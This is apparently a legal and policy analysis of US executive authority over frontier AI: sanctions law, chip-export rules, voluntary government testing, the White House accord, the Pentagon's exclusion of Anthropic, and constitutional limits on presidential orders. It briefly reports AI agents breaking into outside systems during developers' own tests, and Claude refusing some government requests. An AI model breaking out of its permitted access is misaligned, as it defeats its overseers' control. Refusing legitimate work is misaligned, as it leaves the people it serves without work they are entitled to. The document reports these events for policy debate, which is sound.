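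### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president can also require people to keep records of these transactions and report on them under oath. When LawAI wrote its memorandum, IEEPA had been the only or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976.

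A president could use it to impose something close to a testing mandate. LawAI suggests that the government might require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The requirement could apply to every developer above a compute threshold. Almost all of them want foreign customers, so few could avoid it without giving up a lot of revenue.

One obvious obstacle is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict, "directly or indirectly", imports or exports of information or informational materials in any format, such as publications, films and photographs. In 2020, two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly because people used the app to share videos and other material of the kind the amendment protects.

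An AI model's answers are mostly text, images and computer code, so they look like informational materials too. The Treasury Department reads IEEPA's exception for such materials as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer after the user asks. If a court accepted that reading, the government could restrict the service of producing new answers, but it might have more trouble restricting the weights, which exist beforehand. LawAI considers weights easier to restrict than source code in a free-speech dispute, because they instruct a computer and no human can read them. No court has settled whether weights count as informational materials under IEEPA.

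ECRA has no exception equivalent to the Berman Amendment, which is one reason for a government to prefer export controls. Legion raised the amendment against the Fable 5 directive anyway.

IEEPA could apply to Larkfield's training run only if a foreign party had some interest in it. If a foreign investment fund owned 5% of the company, the government might argue that the fund had an interest in Larkfield's computers and in everything Larkfield did with them. Courts have read "interest" broadly in cases about terrorist financing. But the same argument would cover most large American companies, and the president would still need to identify a threat from abroad. The risk that a foreign government will steal the weights might count, but it is hard to describe an American company losing control of its own model as a foreign threat. The Supreme Court's ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs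 also makes broad readings of the Act harder to defend.

### Customers who rent computing power

Commerce has come closest to using IEEPA against training runs with a rule it proposed on January 29, 2024, for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and report any transaction in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Biden's 2023 order set the initial threshold for such models at 10^26 operations on a cluster of the same size as in its reporting rule for developers.

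The proposal relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015, and LawAI found that it caused much less controversy than the use of the DPA. Commerce does not appear to have finalized it. The proposal would have required a report to Commerce if a French company rented machines in Virginia for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, but not if Larkfield, an American company, did the same run on its own cluster.

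Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The newest rule, an interim one that BIS released on November 16, 2026, restricts this and took effect three days later. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips for use in a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies with a parent in one of those places.

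The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a given chip, this is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at the 40% utilisation assumed for Larkfield's cluster, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations:

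10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10.6 years

The limit is less than a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order. BIS wanted to deny computing power to particular customers, and it set the limit far below what anyone would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Brazil starts selling too much capacity to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence to continue, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to such customers have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement.

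Lawyers have questioned whether ECRA allows all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that the Remote Access Security Act still isn't law. BIS claims that its 2023 chip rules already prohibited much of this business, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), though some companies thought they were renting lawfully.

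Even so, the rule has a stronger legal basis than the Fable 5 directive. It relies on controls over chips, which are undoubtedly controlled items, and a change in how someone uses them abroad fits the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer. BIS also published its reasoning and is taking comments until January 19, 2027, although the rule is already in force. The licence requirement for existing data centres is legally weaker because, according to WilmerHale, BIS had not identified which prohibition those licences would lift.

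None of this applies to Larkfield's cluster in Texas. If Larkfield trained its next model in Malaysia, a separate part of the new rule would apply to its supplier. That part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports on the products. BIS would then know how many chips Larkfield had in Malaysia, but nobody would have to tell it what Larkfield was training on them.

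## Voluntary testing and government leverage

Federal officials examine some frontier models before release, with the developers' agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, has tested models on this basis since 2024. President Trump ordered a separate framework for models with strong cyber capabilities in June 2026, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September. A company can legally stay out of all three, but doing so may be expensive, as it was for Anthropic this year when it refused terms that the Pentagon wanted.

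### What CAISI tests

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that their developers had not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write malware, testers can't see what an attacker could do after getting around the refusal. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments,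 so a government weapons scientist can check a model's answers against information that most of the developer's staff may not see.

CAISI focuses on dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, and CAISI has since reported on Chinese models that anyone can download. Most of the 40 evaluations appear to remain unpublished, as do the agreements.

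Larkfield could decline to sign without legal consequences, because NIST is not a regulator and no statute penalises a developer for keeping CAISI out. Signing would not oblige Larkfield to act on bad results either. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can still release a model after an alarming evaluation.

### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026, administration officials discussed making government approval of new AI systems mandatory, after Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. A draft executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump was due to sign it in late May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" and worried about competition with China. His former AI adviser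 David Sacks had reportedly raised objections with him in person. The order Trump signed on June 2 made participation voluntary and cut the maximum review period to 30 days, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

Section 3 of the order, as the Federal Register printed it, sets up the process in stages:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for how capable a model is at cyber operations.
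- The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that standard.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together.

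This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it does not go out of date as a compute threshold does. But because the benchmark is classified, Larkfield could not determine for itself whether its model was covered. The benchmark also measures only cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered.

The text counts the 30 days of government access back from the model's release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release that news reports often cited. These partners, such as banks or utilities, can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals get anything similar. Even with this earlier date, the government could get access quite late. Larkfield will finish training in mid-March 2027 and release its model in September. If partners received it at the start of September, the government's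 30 days would begin in early August at the earliest, after Larkfield's engineers had been using the model for months.

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 also limits what testers can do. Automated tests fit easily into a month, but a long attempt by skilled people to break into a realistic network may not, especially if the testers want to repeat it after the developer makes changes.

The order promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property, but under a standard clause it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a contract or another law, such as the criminal statute against federal employees disclosing trade secrets.

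Section 3 ends with the clause disclaiming any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Commerce still issued the Fable 5 directive ten days later.

The agencies had until August 1, 60 days, to design the framework. On August 3 the White House said it had finished, but it did not release the document or say how the government would measure models or when companies would start using the process (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials met leading technology companies the next day. The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and there appears to be no public list of the companies that have joined.

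One detail that did come out is that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption spares smaller developers a delay that their Chinese competitors would not face. It is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones of the same ability. A company that finds a serious problem in a model on its own servers can switch the model off, but it cannot take back parameters that people have already downloaded.

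### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the head of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

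Each signatory agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not unintentionally break into other systems. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator must also assess it. A board committee must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

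Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. However, none of the four commitments gives one company the right to inspect another.

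| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Government evaluators | Government agencies, with the NSA deciding which models count | The company's own staff, an auditor it chooses and a board committee |
| What they check | What a model can do that threatens national security | Cyber capabilities | Whether the company's own controls work |
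| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During training and deployment |
| Who has joined | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Not public | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia |
| What outsiders can see | A few reports | The order, but not the framework | The accord's text |

Of the three, only the accord expressly covers training, and therefore the months when only Larkfield's engineers would be using the model. It also involves the government least. The target dates that the companies accepted on December 3 make it more specific, but they are only promises, so a company that misses them breaks no law.

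Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the government should play, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group's charter directs it to review how agencies learn of breaches and hacks, and to recommend stronger responses under the agencies' existing powers.

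A task force that a president announces in a social media post has no power over private companies. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing the White House had released by early October gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. But its members have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson chairs the agency that is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Michael is a senior official at a department that buys AI and has already excluded one developer. Those powers gave weight to the Force's October demand that companies disclose incidents.

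### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

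Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human involved, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. Pentagon officials argued that a commander could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when needed, though they did not accuse Anthropic of secretly sabotaging it. They had some evidence for this doubt, since according to the court record Claude had refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A disagreement over a sensitive operation overseas added to the department's concern, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

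On February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal determination on March 3 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers of information technology. He found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was urgent. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

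The determination was so severe because it barred contractors as well. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude by ending its contract. The designation also forced other companies to choose between Claude and their defense work, at least for any project that involved both. Officials had also raised the Defense Production Act during the dispute, though forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would be hard to reconcile with calling it a security risk.

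Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a separate procurement statute, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
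| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that enforcing contract terms openly and in good faith did not make Anthropic an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment. She wrote that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

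The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The word ends a statutory list that begins with sabotage and malicious code, and Anthropic argued that it too must involve a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the free speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's public views.

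Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Her reading fits the statute's purpose better than the majority's. Every software company designs its product to do some things and not others, so if motive is irrelevant, almost any supplier would count as manipulating its product. The majority's best answer is that the department must still show a risk to national security, and a model that may refuse an order during an operation is a more plausible risk than an accounting program with limited features.

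The two rulings are compatible on statutory wording, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions. The courts' conclusions about why the government acted are harder to reconcile. The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out, so Anthropic's victory in California is of little practical help for now. The exclusion does not cover the whole federal government, and Business Standard reported in June that the NSA was still working with Anthropic. Under Order 14409, the NSA's director would also decide whether Anthropic's next model is a covered frontier model.

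Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. It argues that the panel turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that Hegseth denied the company its right to notice and a chance to respond. The panel had considered any procedural failings harmless because a response would not have changed his decision. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

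### What the government can use to get agreement

The Pentagon used its buying power to make a developer remove restrictions from a model. A different administration could use that power to demand more testing, since an agency can write almost any lawful safety requirement into a contract. But this works best on companies that want government business. Larkfield has no government contracts for the Pentagon to cancel. The Pentagon might try to bar defense contractors from using Larkfield's model, which would hurt Larkfield if its customers included large manufacturers. However, even on the D.C. Circuit's reading, refusing to let CAISI test a model does not obviously "manipulate" anything.

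Companies might accept voluntary testing to avoid a statute, but the threat of one is weak while Trump is in office because he has ruled out federal regulation of AI. The threat of action against a single company is much more credible after the Fable 5 directive. Anthropic promised Commerce early access to its frontier models when the controls were lifted, and other developers could see what led to that promise.

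Much of the pressure is private. White House officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April to discuss Mythos, when the administration wanted more federal agencies to be able to use it. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before they resorted to the directive. Outsiders usually learn of such requests only when a company refuses. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that joining the framework may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

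That is probably true for the few companies officials already know, but it is less true of a newcomer like Larkfield. Companies under this pressure also lack the protections a rule would give them, such as a published standard, a chance to comment and a decision that a court can review.

### How well can voluntary testing work?

Voluntary testing has been quick. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without a new statute, while Commerce's 2024 reporting rule was still unfinished almost 15 months after the order behind it. NIST says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with AI. Testers and developers also need each other's knowledge, because government scientists know what makes a pathogen dangerous and a developer's engineers know how to get the best performance out of their model. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI's technical and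 national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

The best argument for the voluntary approach is the access it has given the government. Biden's reporting requirement would have given Commerce the results of whatever tests a developer chose to run. Under the agreements, CAISI often gets the model itself, with safeguards turned off. A company compelled to cooperate might hand over only what the law required.

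Still, a mandate and cooperation can coexist. Airlines must obey the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, and pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. CAISI has less of that separation, because it sits in the same department as BIS and answers to the secretary who signed the Fable 5 letters. Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led to those letters, and nobody has reported that it came from a CAISI test. But a cautious developer might now wonder what the department would do if a CAISI test produced an alarming result.

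Companies can refuse voluntary testing. Meta was not among the five developers that had signed with CAISI in May, and Larkfield has not signed either. The gap may look small today because those five train many of the most capable American models. But the companies most willing to let the government test their models are also likely to be the ones that already test carefully, while a developer that has skipped its own safety tests has the most to lose from government testing.

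Competition makes refusal more tempting. Suppose Larkfield and a rival both plan to release similar models in September. If only Larkfield waits 30 days for government testers, it may lose customers to the rival. A mandate would delay both companies equally, but it would not delay a developer in China, which was Trump's stated worry when he postponed signing the order.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements with CAISI when their agents broke into outside systems this summer. The break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, so a compulsory test just before release would also have come too late. They are stronger evidence for rules on how developers contain their models during training and internal use than against voluntary testing.

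The arrangements also depend on consistent policy from the administration. In about three months of 2026, it considered mandatory approval of new models, disclaimed it in an executive order, required a licence for two of Anthropic's models ten days later, withdrew that requirement after another 18 days, and finished a testing framework that it kept secret. A future president could cancel the framework by signing an order, or let the CAISI agreements lapse by cutting the office's staff. Some bills in Congress would write CAISI into statute, making it harder to abolish, but Larkfield could still turn CAISI's testers away unless the law also required developers to admit them.

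## Constitutional and statutory limits on a president acting alone

Larkfield can turn CAISI's testers away because the president has only asked developers to let them in. A president could sign an order requiring developers to do so, but Larkfield would have to obey only if the Constitution or a statute gave the president that power, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explained after Biden signed his order in 2023.

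Suppose a future president signs three orders without waiting for Congress. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and is enforced by the Commerce Department. Suppose also that Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) past December 11, since the reporting order would otherwise lose its best legal basis.

| Order | What Larkfield must do | Where the government would look for power |
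|---|---|---|
| Reporting order | Tell Commerce about its run, including the size, location and security of the cluster | Section 705 of the DPA |
| Testing order | Keep the finished model off the market until a federal office has tested it | The DPA's powers to inspect and allocate, and export controls |
| Licensing order | Get Commerce's permission before it starts training | The same statutes, IEEPA and the president's own constitutional powers |

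### Truman and the steel mills

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. A national steelworkers' strike was due to begin within hours. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

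Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. The government did not claim that any statute authorised the order. Two existing laws, including the DPA, let the president seize property under certain conditions, but the government had not met those conditions and called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Black also rejected the constitutional arguments. He reasoned that the commander in chief's power over the armed forces does not extend to taking private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production, and that the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed does not let the president make laws.

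Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done about the subject:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. Anyone who challenges it has a hard case to make.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has to rely on independent constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which silence from Congress can sometimes help the president.
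- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Justice Jackson considered Truman's power to be at its "lowest ebb" when he seized the steel mills, because Congress had passed statutes on when the government could take over a plant and Truman had used a different method. In 1947 Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes, and voted against it.

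A president can be in a weaker legal position when a statute covers the subject than when none does. A president who used the DPA to ration computing power but skipped the scarcity findings it requires, arguing that AI was moving too fast, would be repeating Truman's argument that the statutory procedure was too cumbersome.

Truman lost even though Congress did not object to the seizure. He reported it to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later to say that Congress could reject it, but he got no response. A president who signed the testing order could likewise lose even if Congress did not object.

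### What an agency can do with a president's order

The president would leave enforcement to Commerce, but agencies also face legal limits. Under section 558(b) of title 5, printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency can impose a sanction or issue a substantive rule or order only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The Act defines sanctions to include fines, prohibitions and licence requirements. The Supreme Court decided in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, so Larkfield would sue Commerce or its secretary, as the steel companies sued Sawyer.

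Congress has exempted regulations under the Defense Production Act (DPA) and decisions under the export control statute from section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemptions remove one ground for a lawsuit but don't expand Commerce's powers, which come only from statute. Larkfield could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the DPA or the export control statute.

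Courts would also defer less to Commerce than they once did. For forty years, under a 1984 case called *Chevron*, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice on June 28, 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to the agency simply because the statute is ambiguous.

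A judge must therefore now be persuaded that covering commercial AI models is the best reading of the DPA, not just a reasonable one. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still deliberately give officials discretion by statute. Section 705 of the DPA does so by letting the president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", though the judge still decides the limits of that discretion.

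### The major questions doctrine

Some claims of agency power need stronger support than the ordinary best reading of a statute. The Supreme Court formally adopted this rule, the major questions doctrine, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power, which would cut coal's share of production from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. No existing coal plant could have met the limits without producing less electricity, investing in cleaner plants or buying credits.

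The Court said that in "extraordinary cases" the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the power an agency claims should make judges hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to grant it. In such cases a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough, and the agency must show "clear congressional authorization" (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022).

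Several of the earlier cases that the Court cited resemble possible AI orders. The Food and Drug Administration could not use its authority over drugs and devices to regulate tobacco. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could not use its power to prevent the spread of disease as a basis for banning evictions nationwide, and the Court noted that Congress had declined to extend an earlier ban. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration could not require 84 million people to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The Court rejected the agencies' claims even though it accepted that they had some basis in the wording of the statutes.

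The major questions doctrine has always been controversial, partly because nobody has settled how big a question must be to count as major. A rule that costs one industry billions of dollars probably qualifies, and a new form for a dozen companies probably doesn't, but it is unclear whether many rules between those extremes would.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In February 2025 President Trump began announcing tariffs under IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, relying on the power it gives the president to "regulate" imports. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this power does not include tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

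Six justices agreed that the usual meaning of "regulate" does not include taxing, and the government could not name any statute in which it does. None of the eight other verbs listed alongside it in IEEPA, such as "block" and "prohibit", involves raising revenue. The Court also rejected the argument that a power to ban imports must include the supposedly smaller power to tax them, because taxing is a different kind of power.

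The six split evenly over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett thought it was another reason to reject the tariffs. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, read IEEPA as clearly allowing tariffs. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes.

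The part of Roberts's opinion on the doctrine is therefore not binding, though it would still worry a government lawyer defending an AI order. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) points out that Roberts applied the doctrine to the president's own actions as well as to those of agencies, and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that Roberts suggested courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over Congress's powers.

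Gorsuch treats the major questions doctrine as a rule that protects Congress by requiring a clear statement, while Barrett treats it as part of reading any statute sensibly in context. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, since nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided the case differently without it.

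That conclusion may not hold for AI training. Only three justices applied the doctrine to tariffs, but the three dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and the exception Kavanaugh proposed covers foreign affairs. An order about an American company training a model in Texas with American staff looks domestic. If the dissenters agreed, there could be six votes for applying the doctrine.

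### Reports on training runs

The reporting order has the best chance of surviving. Section 705 of the DPA expressly lets the president demand reports from private companies, so if the statute covers Larkfield's training run, the order falls into Jackson's strongest category. The order would also change very little, because Larkfield and the small number of other companies above the threshold would have to report their training runs but could continue them.

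Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, agrees with critics who said that Biden's order stretched the Defense Production Act, a supply law, too far. Past presidents mostly used the Act for tangible shortages or production problems, as when President Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline. Mehra thinks Biden's order would have been in serious doubt because courts are paying more attention to the separation of powers.

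The same history can support the government. Mehra recounts that Congress kept widening the Act's definition of national defense, adding energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Mehra also accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" his disclosure requirements from section 705. LawAI considers the main public arguments against the 2023 order legally dubious. But it notes that President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on American businesses.

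The outcome of the case would probably depend on the details of the order. As with Biden's order, questions about industrial capacity would be the easiest to defend, and a judge would have little reason to object to them under the major questions doctrine. Each extra question about the model's behavior would make the request look less like a survey and more like safety regulation.

### A test before release

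To defend the testing order, Commerce would have to combine powers that Congress gave it for other purposes. It might call the test an "inspection" of property under section 705, then claim that its power to allocate facilities lets it hold the model back until the inspection is over. Each step might be arguable on its own, but Larkfield would reply that, even together, the two powers do not let Commerce control what the company can sell.

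Under Jackson's scheme, the order would at best fall in the "zone of twilight". The president's power would be at its "lowest ebb" if the president had ignored conditions in the statutes that Commerce relied on.

The major questions doctrine could decide this case. In the DPA's 76 years, no president appears to have used it to keep finished software off the market until officials had tested it. Roberts wrote that when Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it does so explicitly and with strict limits. Congress is just as explicit about testing products. The statutes on new drugs and aircraft designs require the maker to get approval and specify what it must prove and which agency decides. It would be odd if Congress had given the president a similar power over AI models in a 1950 law about military supplies without specifying any of these details.

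Commerce would answer that the order is far smaller than a national vaccine mandate, because it affects only companies that can afford a run above 10^26 operations and doesn't require a model to pass the test. But only the government can give the test. If the testing office has a six-month queue, Larkfield waits six months, and an official who dislikes the model can hold it back by never scheduling it for testing. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence broadly enough to include any agency approval or "other form of permission", so a judge might well treat the testing order as a licensing scheme.

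The office also needs money. If it tested 20 models a year and each took 15 people two months, it would need 50 full-time testers. At $300,000 each, including their share of the computing costs, they would cost $15 million a year. The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress, and federal law requires agencies to spend each appropriation on its stated purposes. A president might find the $15 million in an existing research budget with broad enough wording. Congress could then end the testing with one sentence in the next spending bill, though the president could veto that bill.

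### Permission to train

A judge could reject the licensing order without mentioning the major questions doctrine. The DPA covers supply, export control law covers transfers abroad or to foreigners, and IEEPA covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. None of them gives Commerce general authority over Americans who train a model in the United States and keep it there, so Justice Kagan's text-based approach in the tariff case would probably be enough to defeat the order.

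*Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), also cited in *West Virginia*, shows how reluctant the Court is to infer licensing powers. Congress had given the attorney general power over the registrations that doctors need to prescribe controlled drugs. He claimed he could revoke the registrations of doctors who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide, which Oregon allowed. The Court rejected this claim, even though a registration system already existed and the statute let him revoke registrations that were inconsistent with the public interest. AI training runs have no existing licensing system that a president could try to extend.

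A licence requirement imposed by the president would also be hard to enforce. If Larkfield started training without a licence, neither the president nor Commerce could create a crime or a fine to punish it. If officials went to Texas and switched off the cluster, the case would look a lot like *Youngstown*, except that Truman took control of private property to keep it running and this president would be stopping it.

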